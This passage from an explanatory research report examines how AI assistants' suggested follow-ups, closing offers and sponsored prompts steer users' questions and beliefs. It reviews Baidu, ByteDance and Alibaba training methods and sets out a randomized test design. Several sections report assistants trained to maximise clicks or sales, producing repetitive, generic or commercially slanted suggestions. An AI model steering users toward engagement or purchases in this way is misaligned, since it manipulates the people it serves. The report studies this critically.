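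People who saw stories about particular events wrote more concrete searches than those who saw stories about broad trends. Searches by people who saw conflict headlines returned more conflict headlines than the control group's searches did, by 8.9 percentage points, but there were so many combinations of headline and search to test that this result could easily be chance.

Many of the effects were small. The influence of a headline faded over later searches and didn't build up, even though people saw new headlines of the same type every time. If menus work the same way, the wording of a suggestion would affect the next typed question a little and later ones hardly at all. But six searches take only a few minutes, and someone who uses an assistant every day sees far more suggestions than that.

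An ordinary answer can also suggest the next question by giving the user options to ask about. In the health trial by Sayres and colleagues, a user of the baseline assistant asked about treatments for insomnia, got a set of recommendations, and then asked which sleep medications aren't habit-forming.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, looked for this pattern in 234,839 WildChat conversations from 2023 to 2025. Users' messages were 4.6% less varied by the 70th turn than at the start. In a sample the researchers read, users' follow-ups tended to depend heavily on the previous answer. When an answer was one standard deviation more varied than usual, the user's next message was on average 0.5% more varied.

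These differences are small, and the answers may not have caused them. People who write 70 messages may just be absorbed in one task, and a user with wide interests may get varied answers and go on to ask varied questions. Still, conversations seem to narrow somewhat as they go on, with or without suggested follow-ups, so a designer who sees people's questions narrow after the first suggestions appear can't assume that the suggestions are the cause.

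### The dispute over search suggestions

Search engines have long suggested questions as people type. Robert Epstein, a psychologist who ran experiments on biased search rankings, argues that these suggestions can swing elections. In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) describe an experiment in which 661 Americans read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia and then used a mock search engine.

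Most participants saw one candidate's name in the search bar with four suggestions beneath it. Clicking a positive suggestion led to results that favoured that candidate, while clicking a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. A control group saw no suggestions and went straight to slanted results.

Support for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1% in the control group and by 35.6% among people who saw four positive suggestions. It rose by only 1.8% among those who saw three positive suggestions and one negative, and fell by 43.4% among those who saw four negative suggestions. Epstein and colleagues conclude that search suggestions could turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into a 90/10 split.

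The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Adding four positive suggestions to favourable results made almost no difference, so the results seem to have changed people's minds, and the suggestions only determined which results they read. On a real search engine, a negative suggestion wouldn't necessarily lead to pages that favour the opponent. The 90 to 10 split also comes from adding the shifts in two separate groups (35.6 and 43.4), and no group moved that far.

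A more basic problem is that the control group didn't write any searches, so the experiment can't show what people would have asked without the suggestions.

Much of the public dispute is about a further claim, that Google has actually steered voters. Google rejects this claim and says it rests on flawed methods, according to Government Technology's *Are Google Algorithms Steering Voters to the Left?*. Reason's *Does Google Secretly Manipulate Us To Vote for Democrats?* calls the evidence flimsy. One of Epstein's estimates for the 2016 US election was based on just 95 voters, The Daily Signal reported, and it concerned search results rather than suggestions.

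Epstein and colleagues' evidence on suggestions comes partly from screenshots, including an August 2016 set comparing what Google, Bing and Yahoo suggested for Hillary Clinton. A single list is weak evidence because people see new suggestions as they type more or follow one suggestion to the next. A list usually has at most ten suggestions, but *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) collects up to 270 for one search term before following any of them further.

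The Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) notes that even some scholars who think Epstein is wrong about the political impact have begun to pay attention to his experiments on how voters respond to search results.

A single negative suggestion among four got more than 40% of the clicks, which is the most useful result for menus. The three positive ones averaged less than 20% each, so the negative one got a little over twice as many clicks as the average positive one. Epstein and colleagues mention much higher ratios, of 10 or 15 to one, in some groups. If people are similarly drawn to bad news about sleeping pills, many would click a question about the pills' dangers, and leaving it off the menu could greatly change what people read.

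### From the question to the opinion

Steering matters more if the question people ask affects what they end up believing. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

When 768 people wrote their own search terms, with no suggestions to choose from, on subjects such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, depending on the subject. The direction tended to match what the person already believed, though only weakly. The match was somewhat closer when 713 other people asked about a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of. Only 8% of this second group said they had meant to confirm their beliefs.

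Leung and Urminsky then assigned people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six subjects, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their assigned search, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. ChatGPT's answers also produced differences of about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

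In another of their experiments, which is closer to a suggested follow-up, 674 people chose a food or drink and wrote their own search, but the search engine secretly showed them results for either the item's health benefits or its risks. People shown the benefits came away with a more favourable view, yet both groups found the results equally useful and relevant. Similarly, a user who follows a menu suggestion to "benefits of melatonin" may not realise they have missed the risks.

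The effect can extend to behaviour. After searching for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, 346 students in the Netherlands chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Searching again didn't correct the problem. In a study of 130 people, a second search left beliefs at least as close to the original ones as a single search did. Asking people to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their view helped more. When they did this before searching, the gap between the benefits and risks groups fell from 1.67 points to 0.87.

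Broadening the answer also changed beliefs. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got a short answer that kept closely to the question, and half got one of about the same length that covered several perspectives. People who read the broad answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 compared with 3.40) and rated the answer as no less useful or relevant.

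These experiments measured how much beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate or whether broader answers lead to broader questions. But they do offer designers a way to limit the harm from a narrow set of suggested follow-ups. If the answer to "benefits of melatonin" also covers the risks, it matters less which option the user clicked.

People's opinions can shift even when they reject a suggestion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI writing tool that suggested endings for their sentences. The researchers had instructed the tool to favour one side.

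On a five-point scale, people who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to the position its suggestions supported than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading ready-made arguments, and that warnings about the bias didn't prevent the shift.

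A follow-up such as "Which sleeping pill is best for me?" should have less influence than the writing tool's suggestions, which stated a position, sometimes with a reason, while people were arguing a case in their own name. The experiments also didn't measure what anyone asked next. But their results are a good reason not to treat people who ignore a menu of follow-ups as if they had never seen it.

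### Why some suggestions broaden and others narrow

Few of these experiments measured both questions and opinions, so findings that seem to conflict are often about different things.

| Research | What people saw | Effect on questions | Effect on opinions or ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* | Hints that each side has its reasons | More questions | Slightly more perspectives |
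| The same experiment | The same hints with links | More questions, but fewer typed | No clear change in perspectives |
| Singh and colleagues | Reminders to look further | Wider range on one topic out of two | More confidence in one's judgement |
| Poudel and colleagues | Headlines of one type | Small changes that faded | Not measured |
| Leung and Urminsky | Broader answers | Not measured | Average belief moved |
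| Science News | One-sided sentence endings | Not measured | Moved towards the tool's position |
| Maier and colleagues | Finished ideas to choose from | Not measured | Ideas closer to the average |

One difference between suggestions is how much thinking they leave to the user. In the car experiment by Maier and colleagues, finished suggestions drew people's ideas towards the average, while the model's questions, which left people something to work out, moved their ideas away from it. The hints and reminders that led people to ask more or broader questions also left them to write the questions themselves.

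This is a reason to add a question such as "Is anything unusual about your days or nights?" to the sleep menu, alongside its three ready-made subjects. A night-shift worker could mention their job in answer to that, but would have no reason to under "habits".

The user's knowledge probably matters too, but the evidence is weak. Singh and colleagues found a clear effect only on music in exams, which participants knew less about than the social media ban (2.4 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale). But music in exams was also less controversial. The measured increases on the two topics were 0.06 and 0.03, and a significant result on only one doesn't show that the effects differed.

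A simpler reason to expect beginners to gain more from suggestions is that they have fewer questions of their own for the suggestions to displace. An expert who arrives with five questions and clicks on three suggestions may run out of time for their own. A beginner who would have stopped after the first answer can only end up asking more. The same suggestions could therefore broaden what beginners ask and narrow what experts ask, and an average over both groups might show no change.

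The conclusion also depends on whether researchers look at each person or at the whole group. The Japanese experiment counted the perspectives in each person's opinion separately. The link version showed opinions that the chatbot had generated before the experiment, so people who clicked the same link on the same policy read the same text. That could reduce the range of perspectives across the group even while each person's opinion included more of them.

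## What suggestions are chosen to achieve: usefulness, clicks or sales

An option on medication could be in the sleep menu because people with insomnia often need to know about it, because it attracts clicks, or because a pharmacy pays for it. The wording might be the same in each case, so a designer who wants to know what the menu is built to maximise has to look at what the company measured when training the software, which figures it used to judge new versions, and who pays. Researchers at Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba have published the training method and test results for some of their suggestions.

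### How Baidu trains suggestions on clicks

Baidu's assistant shows three suggested follow-ups after an ordinary answer. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trains the language model that writes them.

The model receives the user's question, the assistant's answer, the earlier conversation and a profile with details such as age and interests. It also receives questions from Baidu's search logs that other people asked in the same session as this question or a similar one. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old who is interested in fitness asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism. The questions from the logs are about fat loss, the best hours for fasting, and how fasting compares with cutting calories. The model suggests asking about insulin sensitivity, methods for beginners and ways to preserve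 muscle, but not about who should avoid fasting.

A second model then predicts how likely the user is to click each suggestion. It is trained on 14 days of click logs and accounts for each suggestion's place in the list.

Next, the first model writes several menus for the same conversation, and the software scores each menu by adding up its predicted click rates. A menu with predicted rates of 10%, 6% and 4% scores 0.20. The highest-scoring menu becomes a good example, and one that scores far below the average becomes a bad example. Training shifts the model toward writing menus like the good one and away from menus like the bad one. Pairs with a large difference in score affect the training more.

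This score doesn't measure what happens after the click. Someone who clicks and gives up after two lines counts as much as someone who learns they may have sleep apnoea. The score also leaves out questions that users type themselves after a menu gives them the idea.

Min and colleagues compared several ways of training the model:

| Training | Change in click rate | Relevance score | Diversity score |
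|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on clicks | | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| On actual clicks | −1.4% | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| On predicted clicks | +60.2% | 91.2 | 65.7 |
| Full method, with diversity training | +70.4% | 94.6 | 86.0 |

Actual clicks were too noisy to be much use for training. Training on predicted clicks worked far better and made the suggestions more relevant, but it cut the diversity score by 20 points. A suggestion scores well on diversity if it doesn't repeat the user's question, isn't already covered by the answer, and differs from the other suggestions. The sets of suggestions with the most predicted clicks apparently contained more repetition.

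To counter the loss of diversity, Baidu added pairs of menus with similar predicted clicks and trained the model to prefer the more diverse menu in each pair. Removing this step from the full method lowered diversity again and slightly reduced clicks, so in this assistant, at least, more variety did not mean fewer clicks.

### Whether clicks favour familiar questions

A system trained on clicks would probably offer familiar questions, even when others would help people more. Suppose 1,000 people see a menu of suggestions about sleep with room for one more option. If the option is "habits", 300 people click it and gain 1 point of value each, because they have heard most of the advice before. If it is "Is it safe to drive after a bad night?", only 20 people click it, but they gain 50 points each because the answer might prevent an accident. The system would choose "habits" because it gets more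 clicks, although the driving question provides 1,000 points of value in total and "habits" provides only 300.

The training data add to this advantage because Baidu's model starts with questions that people have often asked, and its click predictor is trained only on past suggestions.

*From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a click-trained system at ByteDance. The researchers trained a scoring model on 950,000 pairs of suggestions from the company's assistant Cici. In each pair, a user had clicked one suggestion and ignored the other. Because users favoured the first position, the researchers kept only cases where someone had clicked a lower option, and paired it with an ignored one above it.

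In the simplest version of such a model, the chance that a user prefers one suggestion to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first suggestion's score minus the second's. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

The scoring model gave high scores to all-purpose suggestions. "Make it more concise" scored 1.89 after a request for ten questions about computers, 1.41 after one for a definition of honesty for first-graders, and 1.80 after one for an oath in Tagalog. The scores also depended heavily on wording. After the computer request, "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14, although the two mean nearly the same thing.

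Yin and colleagues point out that these preferences reflect common patterns in what users clicked. People often do want a shorter text. But a model that learns to maximise this score can offer the same few edits after almost any answer, whether or not they help. The score also predicts individual choices only roughly. The main scoring model identified the clicked suggestion in 67% of pairs, and in only 59% when the suggestions came from a newer model that had already been trained to raise this score.

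ByteDance added other rewards to limit the damage, including one for variety and a penalty for text that the original model was unlikely to write. Without that penalty, the suggestion model sometimes produced malformed text that scored highly. The complete system raised clicks by 34% in a seven-day live test. In 100 test conversations with three suggestions each, a language model also rated 80 more suggestions as useful from the complete system than from the original one. Six people then reviewed the ratings.

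Clicks and usefulness can therefore rise together, especially when the original suggestions are poor. But the reviewers judged only the suggestions shown, so three sound questions about sleeping habits could get full marks even if the list left out an important subject.

The claim about familiar questions is partly right. Strong training on predicted clicks made Baidu's menus more repetitive, and ByteDance's scoring model gave higher scores to suggestions that would fit any conversation. But Baidu's diversity score compares options within a single menu, so it can't show whether everyone sees the same three suggestions. The test of conversation starters in *Bridging Passive and Active* is better evidence of that.

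### What Alibaba counts as quality

In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose a different reward for a shopping assistant at Alibaba's international business. One reason is that a new assistant has few clicks to learn from, whereas Baidu's method used more than 20 million records of user interactions. They also argue that people may click suggestions that are misleading, that add nothing, or that the assistant can't answer.

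The prompt instructs the model to judge how clear the shopper's intention is. If it is unclear, the model should guess three things the shopper might want. If it is clear but broad, the options should narrow it, and if it is already specific, they should broaden it to related or alternative subjects. The model must write every option in the shopper's voice, for example, "I'm buying a gift for a friend. Any suggestions?"

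Another language model scores each suggestion on three criteria:

- Answerability: a real shopper might ask the question, and the assistant can deal with it.
- Factuality: the question doesn't assume anything false or impossible, such as earbuds that never need charging.
- Information gain: the question adds something to the original request.

The software multiplies the three scores, so a suggestion that gets zero on one criterion gets zero overall. It then averages the results across the menu. In later rounds, training focuses on requests for which the model writes both good and bad suggestions, since these are probably the requests it handles least reliably.

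The scoring model's instructions show what information gain means in practice. If a shopper writes "I want to buy a router", an approved follow-up asks for Xiaomi routers under 2,500 Philippine pesos that support Wi-Fi 6, though the shopper hasn't mentioned a brand, a budget or a technical standard. "Are there cheaper phones?" fails because its budget is vague, but someone who doesn't know the prices may want to ask exactly that. The reward therefore favours options that make assumptions about the buyer, much as the ticked answers in ChatGPT's shopping forms do.

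Answerability also depends on the business. The instructions rule out medical advice and other subjects outside shopping, which is sensible for a shop's assistant. But none of the three criteria rewards helping someone decide not to buy. A question about whether an old router only needs a new cable might meet them, but the reward gives the model no particular reason to suggest it.

After training, the model gave three suggestions that all met every criterion for 86.1% of test requests, compared with 36.7% before training and 75.4% for the best commercial model tested. The judge was also a language model, and it agreed with human annotators 90.4% of the time. The test used essentially the same criteria as the training, so it shows that the model learned them, but not that they are the right ones.

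In a live comparison with another version trained by reinforcement learning, chat activity rose by 6.81%, the number of buyers by 6.24%, orders by 8.47% and the value of goods sold by 12.81%. Sales value grew faster than orders, so the average order was worth about 4% more. Shoppers may have found better products, or the suggestions may have led them to more expensive ones. Data on returns and later complaints would help show which happened.

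Sun and colleagues don't compare their reward with one based on clicks, so the experiment can't show that rewarding quality works better than rewarding clicks. Their training also begins with menus that users had clicked, and the company still judged the result by chats and sales, although the reward ignores clicks. They report that versions of the system that scored better on their criteria also had better live results, but they base this on only three versions. The live test suggests that usefulness matters to the company largely as a way to increase activity and sales, which a designer couldn't tell from the reward alone.

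### Closing offers

A closing offer is harder to trace to a particular reward, because the model writes it as part of the answer. Users still have strong views about its purpose. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) described ChatGPT's constant "Would you like…" questions as "annoying, manipulative, and even a tad stressful", and said they seemed to demand a reply, even if only "No, thanks". A user who wanted to ask something else also had to steer the conversation away from the offer, for instance from a ten-week meal plan to a salad dressing for that evening.

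By the time the article appeared on 11 March, the writer had noticed that ChatGPT now tended to introduce its offers with "If you want", as in an offer to reveal "the one big NYC condo tax deduction many owners miss". The writer found these offers easier to ignore, but still accepted them more often than not. Softer wording may therefore steer people more, though this is one person's experience.

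It makes sense for an assistant to ask before writing a ten-week meal plan, because the plan is long and the user may not want it. A tax deduction fits in a sentence, so an assistant that knows about one could include it in the answer instead of making the user send another message to get it.

The PCWorld writer plausibly assumes that AI companies use these offers to keep people chatting and subscribing, but gives no evidence from inside OpenAI. Five days after the article, OpenAI announced that it was cutting back on teasing phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant. If it had judged the phrases only by how many people replied, it would have had little reason to cut back on them. It may have decided that they annoyed people enough to drive them away, which could reflect concern for users or for subscriptions.

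Closing offers can save a beginner a step. Someone who has just read about two phones can accept "Would you like me to compare prices?" with one word, even if they didn't know the assistant could do that.

*Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) argues that suggested questions can help users of the assistant in Adobe Experience Platform, a complicated product for managing customer data, find out what to do next. A new employee might ask how the software calculates "profile richness" and get a long, correct answer without learning what to do about it. A suggested question about how to monitor profile richness would show them the next step.

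Ten annotators compared two sets of suggestions, the first from a simple prompt and the second from a prompt that included the user's earlier questions and asked for both related topics and next steps. Annotators found the second set more useful in 35.4% of comparisons and the first in 27.8%, and rated most of the rest equal. The second set also did better at revealing what the software could do (33.4% against 23.2%). But one annotator with an engineering role found the first set more useful half the time, so people who know a product well may want something different.

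This supports better suggestions for beginners, but the comparison had no version without suggestions, and the annotators weren't working on tasks of their own. Shen and colleagues also examined what real users asked next. They found that 36% of next questions were unrelated to the earlier ones, 30% expanded on the topic and 11% followed up on the answer. Even a well-written suggestion that continues the current subject would therefore miss what many people wanted next.

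Closing offers can also have a commercial slant without anyone paying for them. Search Engine Land's *LLM nudges*, written by a marketing executive in 2026, reports that 45% of the offers it counted concerned budgets or deals, though it elsewhere puts the share at 48%. The share was above 60% for ChatGPT and Perplexity, and product comparisons came second overall. The article doesn't give its sample size or list the requests, and if most were shopping questions, they would naturally produce many offers about prices. The tally suggests that assistants often assume shoppers care most about price, but it can't show how common such offers are in ordinary use.

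The article advises businesses to publish up-to-date information on deals and to write product comparisons, because assistants steer people toward these topics. If many businesses do this, assistants will have more information about deals, which could make their suggestions about deals more useful and more frequent.

### Questions and conversations that companies pay for

Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-ups in the United States in November 2024. Goodwin reported in *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions* that brands paid for the questions, which were labeled "sponsored", and Perplexity generated the answers. The first partners included the job site Indeed and the grocery chain Whole Foods Market. Perplexity said it needed advertising revenue to share with publishers, because subscriptions alone didn't bring in enough.

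Because Perplexity writes the answers to sponsored questions, brands can't write their own praise, but they still pay to have people consider a particular subject. A sponsored question about a product's benefits could improve people's opinion of it, as one-sided searches did in experiments by Leung and Urminsky. The more users trust an answer because Perplexity wrote it, the more valuable the question is to the sponsor.

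Amazon released conversational prompts in display ads across the web on 22 June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* (2026). These ads can reach people who are reading about something else and haven't asked an assistant anything, so the prompts can supply the first question as well as the next one.

ChatGPT's standard ads don't suggest questions for users to ask. Advertisers supply the ads, ChatGPT answers the user's question, and OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a US test in February for adults on the Free and Go plans, and by August the company had launched ads in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. The ads were first labeled "Sponsored" at the top left of the box. In June, OpenAI changed the label to "Ad" and moved it to the right, as Search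 Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) noted. A visual format followed in October, which OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrates with product pictures and "Learn more" buttons that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, a newer ad format that lets people talk to an agent after clicking an ad. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this labelled conversation is separate from the original one and from ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI is testing the format with selected US advertisers.

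| Format | Source of the question | Source of the answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's sponsored follow-up, at launch | A brand sponsors it | Perplexity | "Sponsored", on the question |
| ChatGPT's standard ad | The user | ChatGPT, with the ad shown separately | "Ad", previously "Sponsored" |
| Sponsored Agent in ChatGPT | The user, after clicking an ad | An agent sponsored by the business | On the conversation |

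In a Sponsored Agent, a business pays for the side of the conversation that answers users. Users can type whatever they like, but the agent represents the seller when it asks clarifying questions or makes closing offers. Users would be wise to treat "What is your budget?" as they would if a salesperson asked it in a shop.

Ordinary suggestions can also affect which ads people see. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and that the system auctions the ad space. When OpenAI began its ad test, it said ads couldn't appear near health topics. Suppose someone asks why their knees hurt after running, then accepts the assistant's offer to compare running shoes. The conversation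 has moved from health to a subject that shoe companies can advertise on. The ad system may treat this as the user's own interest, although the assistant raised it.

This gives a company that sells ads a reason to prefer suggestions about products, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI does so. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers should cover closing offers, which are part of the answer. It is less clear whether the promise covers forms and other menus around the answer.

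Outside researchers could check whether ads affect the suggestions. Users on the Free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a researcher could send the same requests from free accounts with and without ads and count how many suggestions concern products or prices. A higher count in the accounts with ads would be a warning sign. Finding no difference would be less informative, because OpenAI might use the same model for both groups even if it had trained that model to make suggestions that increase clicks or sales.

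## How to measure the size of the steering

To measure how much a menu of suggestions changes what people ask, a researcher needs a group of users who see no menu. Company tests often lack such a group. Counting how many suggestions concern products can reveal a slant in what an assistant offers, but not how much the menu changes users' questions.

### Four groups of users

The sleep menu, which lists medication, habits and medical causes under a general answer, is again the example. When someone first asks about sleeping badly, the software randomly assigns them to one of four groups. One group gets only the answer. The other three also get a menu, with either the usual options, the same options in random order, or different options, such as cost, night shifts and driving after a bad night.

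| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Usual menu and no menu | The steering: the whole effect of showing this menu |
| Shuffled menu and usual menu | The effect of the fixed order |
| Different options and usual menu | The effect of listing these subjects instead of others |
| Different options and no menu | How many more people ask about a neglected subject when a menu lists it |

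The different menu should have as many options as the usual one, with similar length and tone. Otherwise people could click an option because of its alarming wording, and the researcher would credit those clicks to its subject. A designer with many users can also show each person three options drawn at random from a list of ten, then compare people who saw an option about cost with people who didn't.

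The assistant should write its answer before the software adds or withholds the menu. Otherwise, it might omit medical causes because the menu will offer them, and the groups would then differ in more than the menu. Users should also stay in the same group throughout the test. Someone who saw "medication" in the menu on Monday may still have it in mind on Tuesday, and moving them to the no-menu group would make the menu's effect look smaller than it is.

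A test of a clarifying question that lists answers needs one more group, which gets the same question without the list. Comparing the groups separates the effect of the list from the effect of asking.

Researchers can learn less from random assignment once a conversation is under way. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll makes it worse, so their conversations differ partly because of who they are. The researcher can still measure the effect of assigning people to a rude chatbot, but can't treat the difference between a calm and an angry conversation as random.

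The same applies to menus. A menu can affect who carries on, so the people still asking by the fifth message may differ between groups. To study a menu that appears late in a conversation, Fresh and Shin's approach would be to randomise users when they reach that point. The result would hold only for people who get that far.

### What to record

The main outcome is the subject of each user's next question, and "asked nothing more" has to be a possible result. Counting only people who asked something makes the groups with and without a menu less comparable, because a menu can prompt a question from someone who would otherwise have left.

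The researcher should fix the list of topics before the test and base it on questions that people typed without a menu. A list based on the menu would have separate categories for the three options and put everything else under "other", which would hide most of the variety that the menu might reduce. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to build such a list for searches and chatbot conversations. A language model proposed categories, and the researchers merged overlapping ones and trained a classifier on examples they had labelled by hand.

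Whoever classifies the questions shouldn't know which group each one came from. Otherwise, someone who expects the menu to narrow questions may read "Is it worth seeing someone about this?" as a question about medical causes if it came from the menu group and about cost if it didn't. The group is harder to hide for clicked options because their wording is always the same. The software can label those automatically and send the classifier only the typed questions, without the menu. People should then check a sample from each group, because the no-menu group has more typed questions and a classifier that often mislabels them would distort that group's results more.

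To tell whether the steering displaced questions about cost or only delayed them, the researcher should also record whether each user asked about cost at any point in the conversation or in the following week. Counting the different subjects each person asked about helps detect narrowing within individual conversations.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They show what 1,000 users in each of two groups did next.

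| Next question | No menu | Usual menu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication (listed) | 120 | 210 | +90 |
| Habits (listed) | 180 | 280 | +100 |
| Medical causes (listed) | 120 | 140 | +20 |
| Cost | 60 | 28 | −32 |
| Other subjects | 120 | 42 | −78 |
| Nothing more | 400 | 300 | −100 |

A simple measure of steering is half the sum of the differences, ignoring the minus signs. The formula is ½ Σ|p − q|, where p is the share of no-menu users in a row and q is the share of menu users. Here the differences add up to 420, and half of that is 210, or 21% of users. Halving the sum avoids double counting, since a user whose behaviour changes leaves one row and joins another.

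The 21% is a minimum because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If the menu moved 50 people from habits to medication and another 50 from medication to habits, the totals would stay the same even though 100 people had changed their question. In principle, the menu could have changed what every user did and still produced these figures.

Chance also inflates this measure, because it ignores the sign of each difference and so random differences can't cancel out. Two groups of 1,000 people would differ by about 4% on average even if neither saw a menu. A researcher can find the difference expected from chance in a particular test by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating. The 21% in this example is far above what chance would produce, but a result of 5% would be little evidence of steering.

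The total doesn't show whether the menu narrowed what people asked. Questions on unlisted subjects fell from 180 to 70, while 100 more users asked something. The simplest explanation is that the menu drew 110 people away from unlisted subjects and prompted 100 others to ask a question when they would have stopped. This isn't certain, because some people may have dropped an unlisted question and left, while others who would have stopped asked something instead. But in either case, at least 110 people in 1,000 didn't ask next about the unlisted subject they would otherwise have raised. With 1,000 real users in each group, the margin of error on the 110 would be about plus or minus 30.

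Another measure of narrowing is the effective number of question types, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same variety. It equals exp(−Σ s ln s), where s is each type's share of the questions asked. This is the exponential of entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. The result is 5 if users ask five types of question equally often and 1 if they all ask the same type. Among users who asked something, the shares without a menu were 20%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 20%, which gives 4.7. With the menu they were 30%, 40%, 20%, 4% and 6%, which gives 3.8.

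That fall may partly reflect a change in who asked. Suppose the menu didn't affect the 600 people who would have asked anyway, but brought in 100 others who all asked about habits. The effective number would still fall from 4.7 to 4.4, even though the original 600 asked the same questions. A designer should therefore report it alongside the number of unlisted questions per 1,000 users, which doesn't depend on how many extra people the menu brought in.

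The effective number also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the questions. If "other subjects" consisted of twelve equally common subjects in both groups, and the researcher counted each one separately, the same data would show a fall from 7.8 to 4.5. A researcher who chose the categories after seeing the results could make the narrowing look mild or severe.

### Why click share is the wrong number

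Suppose 450 of the 700 users who asked something with the menu clicked an option. Listed questions rose by only 210, from 420 without the menu to 630 with it. Users typed all 420 without the menu but only 180 with it, so clicks replaced 240 typed questions on the same subjects. A company that credited the menu with all 450 clicks, or 64% of follow-up questions, would be claiming more than twice the net gain.

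Click share also misses the menu's effect on typed questions, such as the 32 fewer people who asked about cost.

Online shops have the same problem with recommendations. A shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click a recommended hat, but many such shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people to estimate how many clicks the recommendations caused. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations of some kind.

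Sharma and colleagues couldn't switch the recommendations off, so they looked for products that suddenly became popular while direct visits to the items recommended beside them stayed level. If a thousand extra people visit a page about gloves that recommends a hat, and nothing else has made the hat more popular, any extra clicks from the gloves to the hat are probably due to the recommendation. Across more than 4,000 such surges, about 3% of the extra visitors clicked through. At that rate, recommendations would have caused only about a quarter of the clicks that the same pages normally produced. They call the rest "convenience clicks", which save people a search they would have made anyway.

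Popular products and ebooks were over-represented among the surges, and the estimate covers only one kind of recommendation ("Customers who bought this also bought"). But the estimate roughly agrees with an experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite, in which a Latin American shopping site withheld recommendations from some of its 600,000 test users for a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. Applying the one-quarter estimate to all of Amazon's recommendation traffic gives about 8%.

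The share may well be different for an assistant. A shopper who wants a hat usually knows that hats exist, but a person who sleeps badly may never have heard of apnoea, so a larger share of clicks on suggested questions about sleep may be for questions people wouldn't otherwise have asked. The Amazon result is a good reason to distrust click counts, but it can't be used to work out how much to reduce them.

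### How many users the test needs

The number of users depends mostly on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a menu reduces the share of users who ask about an unlisted subject from 18% to 15%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of users in each group is then approximately:

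n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.18 and p₂ = 0.15, this gives about 2,400 per group, or 9,600 for all four groups.

| Change in the share of users | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| Unlisted subjects, 18% to 7% (the worked example) | about 140 |
| Unlisted subjects, 18% to 15% | about 2,400 |
| Unlisted subjects, 18% to 16.5% | about 10,000 |
| Cost alone, 6% to 5% | about 8,200 |

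Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many users. Studying rare subjects also takes many users, which is a problem because these are the subjects a menu is most likely to displace. A company with millions of users can run studies this large, but a university team may have to group rare subjects together.

The formula assumes one outcome per user. If each person has ten conversations, a researcher can't count those conversations as ten separate people, because someone who asks about cost once is more likely to ask about it again. Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. A designer who compares the usual menu with each of the other three groups would need about 3,200 users per group, instead of 2,400, to keep the overall risk at 5%.

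### Testing an assistant from outside

Researchers who can't change a company's servers can still change what volunteers see in their browsers. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to other websites. They wrote a Chrome extension that could remove the overview from a results page and record what people clicked.

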